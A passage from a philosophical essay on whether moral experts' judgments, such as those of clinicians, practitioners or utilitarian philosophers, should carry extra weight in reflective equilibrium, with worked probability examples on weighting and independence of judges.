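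In reflective equilibrium, expertise in judging particular cases would affect how credible a person's initial judgments are. If the nurse is reliably right about when dying patients should be sedated, her verdict has more initial credibility than a bystander's, even if she can't explain it. Ethical sensitivity matters in a similar way, because someone who misses the daughter's effect on her father is judging a different case. Skills of motivation and action are at most indirect evidence that a verdict is correct. We might reasonably distrust the verdict of someone who never acts on her own moral views, but courage and persistence don't by themselves make a verdict more likely to be correct.

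Weak expertise applies mainly to the later reasoning. Suppose the staff agree that they should sedate this man, and the ethicist proposes the principle that doctors should sedate any patient who asks for it and whose suffering they cannot otherwise relieve. She then points out that the principle also covers a patient in untreatable despair who could live for another ten years. The staff may not have noticed this, and may revise the principle as a result. But the ethicist's skill in drawing out implications gives her no special standing to judge whether sedating that patient would be wrong.

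Analysis can occasionally change the initial judgments themselves. When the daughter calls sedation slow killing, she may mean that the drugs will shorten her father's life, that the doctors want him dead, or that nobody should die without food and water. An analyst can help her find out which of these she believes. If she thinks the drugs will shorten his life, a doctor can tell her whether that is likely, and she may withdraw her judgment before anyone has proposed a principle.

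## The case for giving experts' judgments more weight

An argument for relying more on moral experts in reflective equilibrium needs three premises.

1. The principles that a person reaches in reflective equilibrium are no more credible than the judgments she started from.
2. Some people judge certain moral matters more reliably than others do.
3. We can find out who these people are without already knowing the answers to the moral questions we want to put to them.
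4. So we should give their judgments on those matters more weight.

In the case of the hereditary heart condition, the argument would support giving more weight to the clinicians who want the doctor to warn the patient's sister than to the same number of laypeople who think the doctor's promise binds him.

### Whether reasoning can repair poor judgments

The first premise comes from Brandt's complaint that coherence alone cannot make judgments credible. Cloos (2009), in *The evidential weight of considered moral judgments*, calls this the input objection and thinks that defenders of reflective equilibrium have mostly sidestepped it. Norman Daniels, for example, responded by developing wide reflective equilibrium, which also tests each judgment against background theories. Cloos objects that this explains only how to use the judgments, not why they deserve trust. Daniels agreed that such an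 explanation would be good to have.

Van Thiel and van Delden (2009), in *The justificatory power of moral experience*, reject the premise that we should try to separate good intuitions from bad ones before we start reasoning, as Tom Beauchamp and James Childress do in medical ethics when they appeal to a common morality. They propose instead that judgments, principles and theories start with different degrees of justificatory power, and that each can gain or lose some as the reasoner tests it against the others. They hold that the outcome is justified if the reasoner does this testing well.

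Testing can expose a bad judgment. Anna gave up her view that she could repay her aunt late once she noticed that she profited from it. But she relied on other judgments to reject that view, including her resentment of debtors who behave the same way. Suppose instead that every doctor in a hospital thinks it kind to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient. They could reconcile this judgment with principles about sparing people distress and never meet a conflict, because none of them starts from the judgment that patients are entitled to know.

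Reasoning can improve on its starting points, so the premise is too strong. The argument needs only the weaker claim that, other things being equal, better starting judgments make a better outcome more likely. How much difference they make depends on how much revision the method allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a radical version of the method, due to Michael DePaul, in which a person may undergo something like a moral conversion and abandon most of her initial judgments. It then matters less where those judgments came from. But she still has to judge whether her new outlook is right, and some people may be better at that than others.

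### The people who work in a practice

In ordinary reflective equilibrium, the judgments belong to the person doing the reasoning, whom van Thiel and van Delden call the thinker. They have proposed a version called normative empirical reflective equilibrium, in which the thinker also uses other people's intuitions, which she learns about through empirical research such as interviews and surveys. They write in *Intuitions in Moral Reasoning* (2014) that the purpose is to let the moral experience of people other than the thinker play a role. They hope to draw on the moral wisdom they expect practitioners to have.

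They have applied the model to the case of Ashley, a severely disabled girl whose doctors treated her to stop her growing. An ethicist might feel at once that this was an assault on the child. Under the model, the ethicist would also want to know how it seems to people who lift, wash and comfort such children every day, and would test their answers as well as her own intuition. For instance, she might ask whether a nurse's intuition has lasted and whether it comes from experience with similar children.

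It is unclear how much authority this gives practitioners. Van Delden (1999), an early sketch of the proposal, recommended reflective equilibrium because no single element of it has a special epistemological status. Yet if practitioners usually have moral wisdom, their intuitions would seem to deserve some special status. The two claims are compatible if practitioners' wisdom is a reason to collect their intuitions and take them seriously, but any further weight has to come from testing those intuitions.

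Musschenga doubts that practitioners have this wisdom merely because they are practitioners. He imagines a patient with advanced lung cancer whose oncologist invites her to join a drug trial he is running. She asks her family doctor for a second opinion. It would be odd to ask her neighbour, who is just as impartial but can't infer what the information sheet leaves out. It is less clear that she should also ask the family doctor whether to have her dying grandfather sedated. Musschenga cites a survey of American doctors, published in 2007, in which many respondents, especially religious ones, did not think they had to tell patients about legal procedures they found objectionable, or refer them to someone else. The advice a patient gets on such questions therefore depends partly on her doctor's moral outlook.

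Musschenga allows that the family doctor may still be a moral expert within one tradition of medical ethics. A patient who distrusted mainstream medicine would also look for a doctor who shared her view, and this wouldn't show that there are no medical experts. But since technical skill doesn't guarantee moral skill, he wants researchers to study only the moral exemplars in a profession.

Another argument for relying on practitioners draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that a practice such as chess has internal goods, such as a particular kind of strategic imagination, that only competent participants can fully recognise. If medicine is like this, outsiders must ask doctors and nurses what is good in it. Musschenga accepts the point for composing music, which resembles nothing he has done himself. He finds it much less convincing for medicine, because most people know other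 kinds of caring, and because the morality of medicine includes rules for how doctors treat patients. He adds that the value of self-determination was historically alien to medical traditions. This counts against relying on practitioners alone, since a survey of staff in the hospital where every doctor hides the diagnosis would reproduce a mistake that talking to a patient might reveal.

Restricting the class to exemplars makes the second premise more plausible, since it is easier to believe that outstanding practitioners judge well than that all practitioners do. It also makes the third premise harder to defend, because researchers can identify a hospital's nurses from the staff list but have no such list of its moral exemplars.

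By 2014 Musschenga had proposed that, in a limited domain such as medicine or the treatment of laboratory animals, the initial judgments in reflective equilibrium should come from moral experts. On his account, these experts have the knowledge, training, experience and skills to make justifiable judgments in their domain. An expert in medical ethics must know the relevant concepts, policies and protocols, but does not need to know as much medicine as a physician. She ultimately relies on the values of society at large, as expressed in its policies and other official documents, rather than on her private moral views.

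This makes experts easier to recognise, because we can check whether a person knows the policies and applies them consistently. However, such an expert will also apply an unjust policy well. Her judgments are good evidence of what society's values require in a particular case, but we can't use them as independent evidence that those values are correct.

### Bringing back the competent judge

Cloos tries to improve the starting judgments without relying on a profession. He wants to restore the competent moral judge whom Rawls dropped in 1971, because he thinks dropping her exposed the method to the input objection. He compares her to a person with normal eyesight. In good light, such a person will see that there is an orange on the kitchen counter, but a colour-blind person may get some colours wrong however good the light is.

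Besides competence, Cloos sets four requirements that he takes from the philosopher Robert Audi. The judge must not have inferred her intuition from premises, must hold it firmly, must adequately understand its content, and must not hold it as a hypothesis of some theory. The intuition must then pass three filters.

The first filter removes judgments that people make when they are drunk, hurried, biased, inattentive or short of information. Rawls also excluded judgments from people who are upset, but Cloos asks only whether the emotion fits the facts, as outrage at a flogging may. The second filter concerns upbringing and character. Following David Copp, Cloos says a judge should be suspicious of her own judgments if her early moral training was authoritarian, if she is stubborn or easily swayed by authority, if she finds it hard to admit mistakes, or if her interests depend on other people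 accepting her views. The last filter is a long list of common errors, from fallacies and forgetfulness to one-sided reading. For example, two people may disagree about abortion when each has read only one side's literature.

The inquirer gives each surviving judgment a number for how likely she thinks it is to be true, and judgments with higher numbers have more influence on the principles. This is a version of the weighted view, although it weights judgments rather than people.

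Much of this helps with the third premise. We can find out that someone was drunk or had read only one side without knowing the answer to the moral question. The filter for upbringing is harder to apply. In Cloos's example, a person with proud parents is inclined to lie to cover up a mistake, and he says the true judgment is that she ought to own up. Most readers will agree because they already think such lies are wrong. But honest parents would have shaped her judgment just as much, and Cloos would not want to filter out the result. He wants a standard that separates good upbringing from bad, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply one without making the kind of moral judgments under examination.

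The filters do not clearly favour professionals either. A philosopher who has spent thirty years defending a theory has more to lose than a bus driver if people reject it. The final numbers measure the inquirer's confidence, which may not match her accuracy.

Like Scanlon, many supporters of reflective equilibrium would object on principle to strict filters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think reflection itself should settle what counts as justified. Cloos could partly answer this objection by treating his list of errors as a background theory, open to revision like everything else.

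### How much extra weight

Suppose the question about the patient's sister has a right answer, either "warn her" or "keep the promise", and the two are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. Suppose also, using invented figures, that a clinician gets questions like this right 80 per cent of the time and each layperson 65 per cent of the time. The clinician says the doctor should warn her, and two laypeople say he should keep the promise.

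If warning her is right, the probability that the three would answer this way is 0.8 × 0.35 × 0.35, or 0.098. If keeping the promise is right, it is 0.2 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.085. The first figure is slightly higher, so the clinician has a 54 per cent probability of being right. If a third layperson sides with the other two, that probability falls to 38 per cent.

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush studied the general rule for combining yes-or-no judgments of this kind. A judge who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm, and the answer with the greater total weight wins. The clinician's weight is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and each layperson's is ln(0.65/0.35), or 0.62.

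| Laypeople who disagree with the clinician | Their total weight | Clinician's weight | Probability that the clinician is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.62 | 1.39 | 68% |
| Two | 1.24 | 1.39 | 54% |
| Three | 1.86 | 1.39 | 38% |

This rule gives positive weight to anyone who is right more than half the time. Ignoring laypeople would therefore throw away evidence, which counts against the exclusive view. The clinician makes far fewer mistakes than a layperson, but her opinion is worth only slightly more than two laypeople's opinions.

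These results assume that there is a right answer, that each judge is just as reliable whichever answer is right, and that we know how reliable the judges are. They also assume that the judges make mistakes independently, meaning that, whatever the right answer is, one judge's error does not make another's more likely.

Shared training makes experts' judgments less independent. Suppose five ethicists, each right 80 per cent of the time, all say that the doctor should warn the sister. If they judge independently, their combined weight is 6.93, and the odds that they are right are 1,024 to 1. But if they all studied under the same teacher and always give the same answer, their combined weight is only 1.39, the same as one ethicist's, and the odds are 4 to 1. Three independent laypeople who disagree would then outweigh them. Most professions fall between these extremes. Laypeople can lose their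 independence too, for example by reading the same newspaper or attending the same church, but professional training is often meant to make people judge alike. As Musschenga observes, a particular moral tradition always shapes a professional's moral expertise.

In reflective equilibrium, a good argument may lead a person to reject a verdict that nearly everyone shares, so counting votes does not settle the matter. The rule is still a useful rough guide to how reluctant she should be to accept a principle that contradicts the clinicians. She should be very reluctant if they are as reliable as in the example and largely independent of one another, but much less so if they are repeating what they all learned in the same course.

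### Finding out who is reliable

In the example we knew that the clinician was right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that she is equally likely to be a good judge, who is right 80 per cent of the time, or a poor one, who is right only half the time. The probability that her next verdict is right is then the average of the two, 65 per cent, so her weight is 0.62, the same as a layperson's. She may be a good judge, but we can't give her opinion extra weight until we have some way of telling.

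The credentials problem is that it is hard to check a moral judge's record. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but to check a moral judge in the same way we would need the right answers to a series of moral questions, and if we had them we would have less need of the judge.

Statistics offers a partial solution, because we can estimate judges' reliability from how often they agree, without knowing any of the right answers. If two judges make their mistakes independently and are right with probabilities *p* and *q*, they will agree in a proportion *a* of cases, where 2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1). Three judges give three such equations, which we can solve for all three reliabilities as long as each judge is right more often than not. For example, if a clinician agrees with each of two laypeople in 59 per cent of cases, and the laypeople agree with each other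 in 54.5 per cent, then the clinician is right 80 per cent of the time and each layperson 65 per cent.

This method fails badly when judges share their training. If two clinicians follow the same textbook, which is right in 60 per cent of cases, and a layperson thinks for herself and is right in 65 per cent, the clinicians always agree with each other, and each agrees with the layperson in 53 per cent of cases. With these figures, the equations imply that the clinicians are always right and the layperson is right only 53 per cent of the time, although she is the best judge of the three. People make the same mistake informally when they treat agreement within a profession as proof of its competence.

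Reputation is another possible guide. *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements* (Musschenga, 2010) gives the example of a friend who is good at bird-watching. If he says a distant bird is a hawk, we have reason to believe him because he is dependable. He could have earned that reputation by naming birds that other people then saw close up, but moral reputations are harder to check. Musschenga notes that the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau, who suggested relying on moral exemplars, accepted that people in a pluralistic society will keep disagreeing about who the exemplars are.

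Reputation also depends on who is listened to. In *Can Intuitions Justify Moral Claims?*, Jaggar and Tobin (2024) argue that methods that rely on intuitions are systematically misleading where epistemic injustice is widespread, meaning that people are given less credence than they deserve because of their social position. They argue that trustworthy moral knowledge requires democratic reasoning that takes steps to counter this injustice. For example, if a hospital asked its consultants to name the best moral judges on the staff, they might well name other consultants and overlook a care assistant who spends more time with dying patients than any of them.

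We could instead look, as Rawls did, for habits that should make a person more reliable. Musschenga suggests that a person has some justification for trusting her intuitions if she can show that she knows what might distort them and is willing to reconsider them when there is evidence of distortion. This is a sensible way to decide whom to listen to, but it doesn't tell us whether she is right 80 per cent of the time or 65, and the result in the example depended on that difference.

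Disagreement among experts further weakens the case for deferring to them. If they split evenly on a yes-or-no question, half of them are wrong, so following one picked at random is no better than tossing a coin. If they are equally reliable, their judgments cancel out, however reliable they are in general. Musschenga reports Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's principle that a disputed belief needs confirmation when there is no independent reason to prefer one believer to another, which seems right. We might have such a reason if, for instance, one side had misunderstood the facts.

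Weighting is therefore unlikely to help much with the most disputed questions, such as whether abortion is wrong, because the experts are divided as well. It also makes no difference where everyone agrees. It matters most in cases like that of the patient's sister, where most experts hold one view and most laypeople another. In those cases, we have to ask whether the experts reached their view independently.

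### What feedback a moral judge gets

If we can't measure moral reliability directly, we might infer it from experience. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set two conditions under which experience makes intuitions trustworthy. One is feedback, which Hogarth also required. The other is an environment regular enough that the signs a person notices predict what will happen. Chess meets both conditions, because the rules never change and bad moves tend to lose games.

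The doctor deciding whether to warn the sister only partly meets them. His decision depends on several predictions, such as how likely she is to have the condition and whether the patient will stop seeing doctors if this one breaks his promise. Heredity is fairly regular, and a doctor can notice when a patient stops coming. But he gets more feedback about one choice than the other. If he breaks the promise, he will probably face an angry patient. If he keeps it and the sister dies in another city, he may never hear about it, so after many such cases he could become confident that silence does no harm.

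He also has to decide whether the danger to the sister justifies breaking the promise. His feedback on that decision, like the nurse's on sedation, is mostly other people's opinions. The patient may thank him a year later, but perhaps only because the sister's test was negative. Such reactions don't settle whether he was right the way checkmate settles who won.

Musschenga explains the difficulty with an experiment on choosing a flat. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis gave people 48 pieces of information about four imaginary flats in Amsterdam. Some participants chose immediately, some thought about it first, and others did a distracting task before choosing. Only the distracted group preferred the flat with the most good features, which Dijksterhuis took as evidence that unconscious thought copes better with complex choices. He could score the choices because he had designed one flat to be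 the best.

A moral version of the experiment is possible where people already agree on the criterion. Musschenga imagines doctors who have one donor heart and agree that it should go to the patient who needs it most. The candidates differ in how much pain they are in, how long they can survive without a transplant and how likely the operation is to succeed. Researchers could score each candidate's need and see whether the doctors choose better by intuition or by deliberation. But the experiment would test only how well the doctors apply the criterion, not whether need is more important than, say, the fact that one candidate has three young children. In other cases there is no agreed criterion. Musschenga's examples are prenatal genetic diagnosis and the genetic modification of animals to produce medicines, where nobody can establish even afterwards whether an intuitive judgment was better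 than a reasoned one.

It would therefore help to separate the clinician's predictions from her moral judgment before giving her verdict extra weight. Her predictions about the sister's risk and the patient's behaviour deserve more weight than a layperson's wherever she has had the chance to learn from results. If she shares those predictions with laypeople, some may change their minds about the promise. Those who accept her predictions but still think the doctor should keep his word disagree with her about whether the risk justifies breaking a promise. We have no record from which to work out whether her weight on that question should be 1.39, 0.62 or lower.

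## Judgments shaped by theory and judgments taken from others

Even if we had solved the credentials problem and knew who judges moral cases best, we would have two reasons to hesitate before using their judgments in reflective equilibrium. First, an expert may have relied on the principle we want to test when she reached her judgment. Second, we would be using her judgment to adjust someone else's convictions.

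### The utilitarian and the footbridge

A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A heavy man is standing on a footbridge over the track, and the only way to stop the trolley is to push him in front of it, which will kill him. Helen teaches moral philosophy and has been a utilitarian for twenty years, so she believes the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. She says at once that it would be right to push him.

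Her verdict agrees with utilitarianism, but it gives the rest of us very little reason to accept utilitarianism.

1. A judgment about a case gives a principle independent support only if the person did not reach the judgment by way of that principle.
2. Philosophers often reach their judgments about cases by way of principles they accept.
3. So philosophers' judgments about cases often give those principles no independent support.

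In 1951, Rawls tried to prevent this with a rule against consciously applying principles. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, argues that the rule is too weak, because someone who has absorbed a principle can see what it implies without noticing that she is applying it. Helen may sincerely believe that she judged the case without applying a principle.

Suppose, with invented figures, that philosophers like Helen approve of killing one person to save several in 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and in 90 per cent of the cases where it is wrong. If we start out undecided, her approval raises the probability that pushing the man is right from 50 per cent to only 51. The verdict of a layperson who gets such questions right 65 per cent of the time would raise it to 65. Now suppose that Helen says, to her dismay, that pushing him would be wrong. Philosophers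 like her say this in 10 per cent of the cases where killing is wrong and 5 per cent of those where it is right, so the probability that pushing is wrong rises to 67 per cent. We should therefore give philosophers' verdicts much more weight when they conflict with their theories than when they suit them.

If we also had some separate reason to think Helen a good judge, the fact that she accepts utilitarianism would be some evidence for it. But her verdicts on a hundred further cases would add very little, for the same reason that five ethicists who always repeat their teacher's answer provide no more evidence than one.

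Baderin gives three reasons to expect this problem among philosophers in particular. They know better than other people what each principle implies about a case. They may have a career or their self-respect invested in a principle, and people with a stake in a conclusion tend to reason towards it. Finally, philosophers may have an unusual temperament. Jonathan Livengood and colleagues found that they are less likely than equally educated people to accept what seems obvious without questioning it. This habit is useful in philosophy, but it may also make them less likely to respond to a case directly, though Baderin knew of no study that had tested whether it does.

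She also thinks that the usual descriptions of reflective equilibrium hide the problem. In those descriptions, a person collects her judgments and then looks for principles, as Anna did with her promises. But a professional philosopher typically invents a case, or selects a well-known one, with a debate about principles already in mind. Helen probably first met the footbridge case in a seminar on objections to utilitarianism.

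### Asking the public instead

Baderin concludes that the public's judgments about cases should take precedence over those of philosophers. Philosophers still supply the principles and make the adjustments. The proposal resembles a scientific precaution she takes from Christopher Hitchcock, in which people who don't know an experiment's aim classify the observations. Philosophers who work on other subjects would be less biased than Helen about the footbridge, but Baderin thinks asking people outside philosophy is better still.

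Baderin would ask people only about cases. Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols found that people reject the general principle that a person can deserve extra rewards for lucky talents. But when the researchers described particular people who performed differently only because of natural talent, respondents tended to say that the more talented deserved more. This inconsistency would make it harder to get a theory of justice from the public, but it is encouraging for Baderin, since people who contradict a principle when they judge cases are evidently not deriving their verdicts from it.

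If the respondents disagree, the philosopher should start from the majority's view and hold it less firmly the smaller the majority is. She may eventually reject any of the public's verdicts, but if she always rejects them in favor of her theory, Baderin thinks she is not really serious about reflective equilibrium.

Laypeople may also misunderstand the question. Someone might refuse to push the man because she doubts his body would stop a trolley, which is sensible but irrelevant to the case as described. When Joshua Greene and colleagues studied the footbridge case, they told participants to suspend disbelief, excluded those who reported that they couldn't, and controlled for what the rest thought would really happen. Researchers can deal with some conceptual confusions similarly, for example by explaining the difference between being responsible for something and deserving punishment for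 it, then checking that respondents understand it.

An obvious reply to Baderin is that laypeople have principles too. A Catholic who judges it wrong to push the man because the Church forbids intentionally killing the innocent is in much the same position as Helen. Baderin admits that laypeople have hunches about why acts are wrong, but she denies that most of them hold anything like a theory. She criticises the political theorist Laura Valentini for writing as if citizens were divided into utilitarians, Kantians, followers of Rawls and religious believers with a view about what justice requires. In one study she cites, people could understand the notion of citizenship, but they organised their everyday political thinking around it less than the researchers had expected.

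This is good evidence that few people think in the categories of political theory, but weak evidence that commandments learned in childhood or loyalty to a party have little effect on how they judge a killing. A better defence of the public's judgments is that the public holds a mix of outlooks. Catholics, socialists and people with no settled outlook are unlikely to all err in the same direction. This defence fails in a country where nearly everyone grew up with the same commandments.

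The same test applies to the clinicians who want the doctor to warn his patient's sister about the hereditary heart condition. Their verdict gives independent support to a professional code that allows disclosure to prevent serious harm if they reached it by seeing what happened to families nobody warned, but not if they were following the code.

### Experts who need a theory

Cholbi thinks theory is part of what makes someone a moral expert, whereas Baderin thinks it spoils a person's judgments about cases. Cholbi defends his view against Dien Ho, who pointed out that physicists remain experts even though quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, and inferred that moral experts need not know which moral theory is correct either. Cholbi answers that physicists can leave such a dispute open where their theories predict the same observations. But people turn to a moral expert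 when the "observations" themselves are in doubt, because their intuitions conflict or a case is new to them.

He adds that we expect a moral theory to explain our verdicts as well as imply them. Suppose it is sometimes permissible for a doctor to hasten the death of a terminally ill patient who asks for it. If utilitarianism is correct, facts about welfare make this permissible, and an expert who didn't know that could not explain why it is permissible.

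Cholbi also distinguishes how we discover a theory from what the theory explains. We may come to accept utilitarianism partly because it implies a plausible verdict about the dying patient, even though the theory, if true, is what explains the verdict. Baderin's requirement concerns only discovery, so Baderin and Cholbi could both be right. An expert of Cholbi's kind would give excellent advice, but her verdicts would still be a poor test of the theory she got them from. Someone like Julie, who reliably sees what to do but can't say why, would be a better source of starting judgments.

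### Adjusting other people's judgments

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Baderin's proposal faces another challenge because reflective equilibrium requires judgments and principles to adjust to each other. Anna could withdraw her judgment about repaying her aunt because it was her own. If 70 per cent of respondents say it would be wrong to push the man, Helen can disregard their judgments, but changing her own won't change theirs.

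The philosopher could go back to the respondents, explain utilitarianism and ask whether they now think they were mistaken, much as Rawls's 1951 procedure asks competent judges to reconsider. But then they would know the principle, and she would need new respondents for the next case. Consulting them again would also give the public a part in the reasoning, which Baderin wants to leave to the philosopher because Baderin doubts that a crowd could do such intricate work.

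Alternatively, Helen could let the survey change her mind. She might ask whether her theory has stopped her from noticing something that most people notice, and come to share their view. The judgment would then be hers, and she could adjust it like any other. This raises the question of when other people's disagreement is a good reason to change one's moral beliefs, which also arises about experts.

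### Knowledge without understanding

Scanlon called the search for reflective equilibrium "essentially a first-person enterprise". According to DePaul, when a principle and a judgment conflict, the inquirer must decide by what seems to her most likely to be true. So a layperson who thinks the doctor's promise binds him can't just add the clinicians' verdict to her own judgments. She can note that the clinicians hold that view, which is a fact about them, or she can come to believe it because they say so, which philosophers call moral deference.

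Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, discusses what may be wrong with deferring to someone who gives no reasons. She accepts that a person can gain moral knowledge this way, but they usually don't gain moral understanding. Moral understanding requires judging correctly both that something is so and why, and having six abilities.

| Ability | In the case of the patient's sister |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | She can follow a clinician who explains why the doctor should warn the sister. |
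| Explain it in her own words | She can explain it to a friend. |
| Get from the reason to the conclusion | When she hears about the danger to the sister, she concludes that the doctor should warn her. |
| Do this in a similar case | When she hears that a patient is hiding an infection from his wife, she concludes that the doctor should warn the wife. |
| Get from the conclusion to the reason | When she hears only that the doctor should warn the sister, she can say why. |
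| Do this in a similar case | When she hears only that the doctor should warn the wife, she can say why. |

People develop these abilities by practice, and being told an answer is seldom enough. Hills thinks the abilities matter partly because they help a person judge new cases and partly because acting well requires them. Kant compared a shopkeeper who gives the right change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who does it only because someone told him it was right. He means well and does the right thing, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right, so in her view his action lacks moral worth. A virtuous person responds to those reasons directly. She will ask for advice and talk a problem through, but she tends not to accept a verdict without an explanation.

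Lack of understanding also makes it harder to use reflective equilibrium. Suppose our layperson now believes that the doctor should warn the sister, but only because the clinicians say so. She considers the principle that doctors may break a confidence only to save a life, and then learns that the sister's condition is disabling but not fatal. The clinicians haven't changed their verdict, so the principle needs amending. But she doesn't know whether their reason was how serious the danger is or that the sister has no other way of finding out, so she can't tell how to amend the principle.

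She can still try out principles that would account for the verdict until one strikes her as giving the real reason. Anna was certain about the injured cyclist before she had a principle that explained why. Robert Howell objects to deference because a belief taken from someone else may remain cut off from a person's feelings and her other moral beliefs. Hills replies that an intuition can be just as isolated, and that the connections may come later. Reflective equilibrium is one way to make them.

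### Replies in defence of deference

*Testimony and Moral Understanding*, a 2013 blog post, accepts that understanding is valuable and that we can't get it from testimony alone, but denies that we would understand more by disregarding reliable testimony. This seems right about the layperson, who can believe the clinicians and then look for their reasons. If she refuses to listen, she may instead spend the time inventing better arguments for keeping the promise.

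Hills concedes that deference, though usually less than ideal, is sometimes acceptable. A temperate person drinks one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop at one would be unwise to copy her. Similarly, Hills thinks some people should practise making their own moral judgments, while others would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do.

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, denies that moral deference is any more problematic than other kinds. Philosophers often discuss the case of Eleanor, who enjoys meat, begins to have doubts about it, and accepts a friend's word that eating it is wrong without thinking further. Her deference does seem odd, but Sliwa attributes the oddness of such cases to other features, such as how controversial the question is, or a suspicion that the person wants to avoid responsibility. She contrasts them with an engaged couple who know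 that the richer set of parents would gladly pay more towards the wedding, but are unsure whether it would be fair to ask them. Hardly anyone would object to the couple asking a friend whose judgment they trust.

Sliwa also thinks that people can learn to judge better by deferring to others. A doctor learns to read X-rays partly by accepting a more experienced colleague's opinion on the difficult ones, and a person may learn to recognise unfairness in the same way. If so, deference is sometimes a way to gain the abilities that Hills describes.

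Julia Markovits has argued that even an action based on testimony can have moral worth. If a doctor tells me to take a medicine, I have a good reason to take it, and if I take it for that reason I seem to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that I am responding only to the doctor, who is responding to what the medicine does. This dispute is about how much credit a person deserves for acting on an expert's word, and someone who deserves little credit could still have an excellent reason to believe the expert.

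Sliwa's explanation of Eleanor's case limits the use of experts in reflective equilibrium. Deference looks most reasonable on questions like the wedding, where we can expect a sensible friend to be right, but moral theorists mostly want help with questions like meat-eating, where informed people disagree.

### An expert's verdict as evidence of one's own error

Karen Jones described a man called Peter who opposes sexism and recognises flagrant examples of it but is bad at spotting subtler ones. Some women tell him that certain men are sexist, and he can't see it even when they explain. Jones thinks he should believe them. His impression that nothing is wrong is weak evidence, because he often has that impression when something is wrong.

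In one of Sliwa's cases, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in her class, and Susan can't decide whether this is teasing or bullying. She knows that people make excuses for their friends. She can't simply correct for this, because she doesn't know how large the effect is and might judge them too harshly, so she asks someone who isn't involved.

Evidence that a person is biased has a different effect from an expert's disagreement. If Susan learns that her friendships make her judgment no better than a guess, the probability that she is right falls to 50 per cent, and she should suspend judgment. For the layperson who thinks the promise binds the doctor, one clinician's disagreement lowers the probability that she is right to 32 per cent, on the figures used earlier. Because there are only two possible answers, the clinician's is more likely to be right, and she has reason to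 accept it.

She can take this into account without pretending to share the clinician's intuition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who treat reflective equilibrium as a search for coherence think it depends partly on beliefs about how reliable one's other beliefs are. The layperson can include her beliefs that the clinician has seen many such families and that she has seen none. These count against her judgment about the promise, just as Anna's discovery that she stood to profit counted against her judgment about her aunt. If the layperson later learns that the clinician was repeating a textbook, these beliefs count for less, and her original judgment may regain support.

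### Scanlon's rule

Critics such as Singer and Joseph Raz have complained that wide reflective equilibrium is hardly a method at all, because its defenders can absorb any rival way of arguing into it. Scanlon largely agreed, but he tried to show that the method does rule something out. Under his rule, no one may privilege or exclude a class of considered judgments in advance, so all considered judgments have to compete on what he called a "level playing field".

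The rule counts against privileging the public as well as experts. This is a problem for Baderin, who gives the public's judgments about cases precedence over philosophers' before the reasoning starts. She can partly answer this objection, since she claims only that the public's judgments are independent of philosophical principles, and she leaves all of them open to revision. But if precedence means that Helen's verdict doesn't count at all, Baderin has left out a class of considered judgments.

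Baderin might reply that a verdict produced by a principle is not a considered judgment. Rawls could have said so in 1951, but not later. According to *Does Reflective Equilibrium Solve the Problem?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, none of the filters he kept excludes a judgment because of its origin. Baderin also agrees with Knight that we should not exclude hesitant judgments at the outset, because that decides too much before the reasoning begins. The same reason applies to philosophers' judgments. It would be more consistent to admit Helen's verdict, as Scanlon's rule requires, and give it the small weight it deserves once we know that she is a utilitarian.

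### What a starting judgment needs

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in 2010 for a stricter condition on which judgments to admit than Scanlon would allow. A person might calmly and confidently judge that she is morally required to kill people at random. She has nothing to gain from it and has made no factual mistake, so her judgment would pass the usual filters, and she might build a coherent outlook around it. Kelly and McGrath would exclude the judgment because she has no justification for it.

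Defenders of the method object to this condition for the same reason they object to strict filters like Cloos's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they also compare the would-be killer to a scientist who follows every procedure but never questions his belief in creationism, and whose unreasonable results don't discredit the procedures. Scanlon adds that we can admit that someone has searched conscientiously for reflective equilibrium without concluding that she is justified in accepting the principles she reaches.

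These answers defend the method against the example, but on these answers, following the method is still not enough to make a person's conclusions credible. Kelly and McGrath seem to be right about that. But their condition would give experts little advantage over lay people. Nearly everyone is justified in thinking it wrong to kill people at random, so the condition would exclude a few bizarre judgments and keep most lay judgments.

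Catherine Elgin asks for much less. She holds that a person's initial commitments have a presumption in their favour, so the person needs a reason to give them up. That reason may be a consideration that had no credibility for the person at the start. Elgin wants the presumption because people can make their beliefs cohere by ignoring whatever doesn't fit, and initial commitments tie the result to something besides coherence. Baumberger and Brun, whose account is close to Elgin's, likewise require that enough of a person's final commitments have some credibility of their own.

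Elgin's presumption applies to a bus driver's commitments as much as to a clinician's, so it gives experts no special status. How it applies to Helen depends on when her inquiry starts. If she starts today, her verdict that it is right to push the man is one of her initial commitments, and the presumption protects a judgment that her theory produced. But suppose she remembers that at eighteen, before she had heard of utilitarianism, she thought pushing him would be plainly wrong. That judgment was her own and was not shaped by utilitarianism, so it escapes both Baderin's objection and the objection to deference. If it counts as her starting point, she needs a reason for having abandoned it beyond the fact that utilitarianism implies the opposite, because the judgment was supposed to help her test utilitarianism.

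## What studies of philosophers and practitioners have found

Most people who answer researchers' questions about the footbridge case have only just read it, whereas Helen has known it for twenty years. In the early 2000s, researchers began to find that the intuitions of people new to such cases change with things that should make no difference, such as which of two cases they read first. Many philosophers replied that these findings of bias do not carry over to trained philosophers, which is known as the expertise defence. Its supporters often compare philosophy with physics, where nobody takes laypeople's poor intuitions about matter and motion as a reason to doubt physicists.

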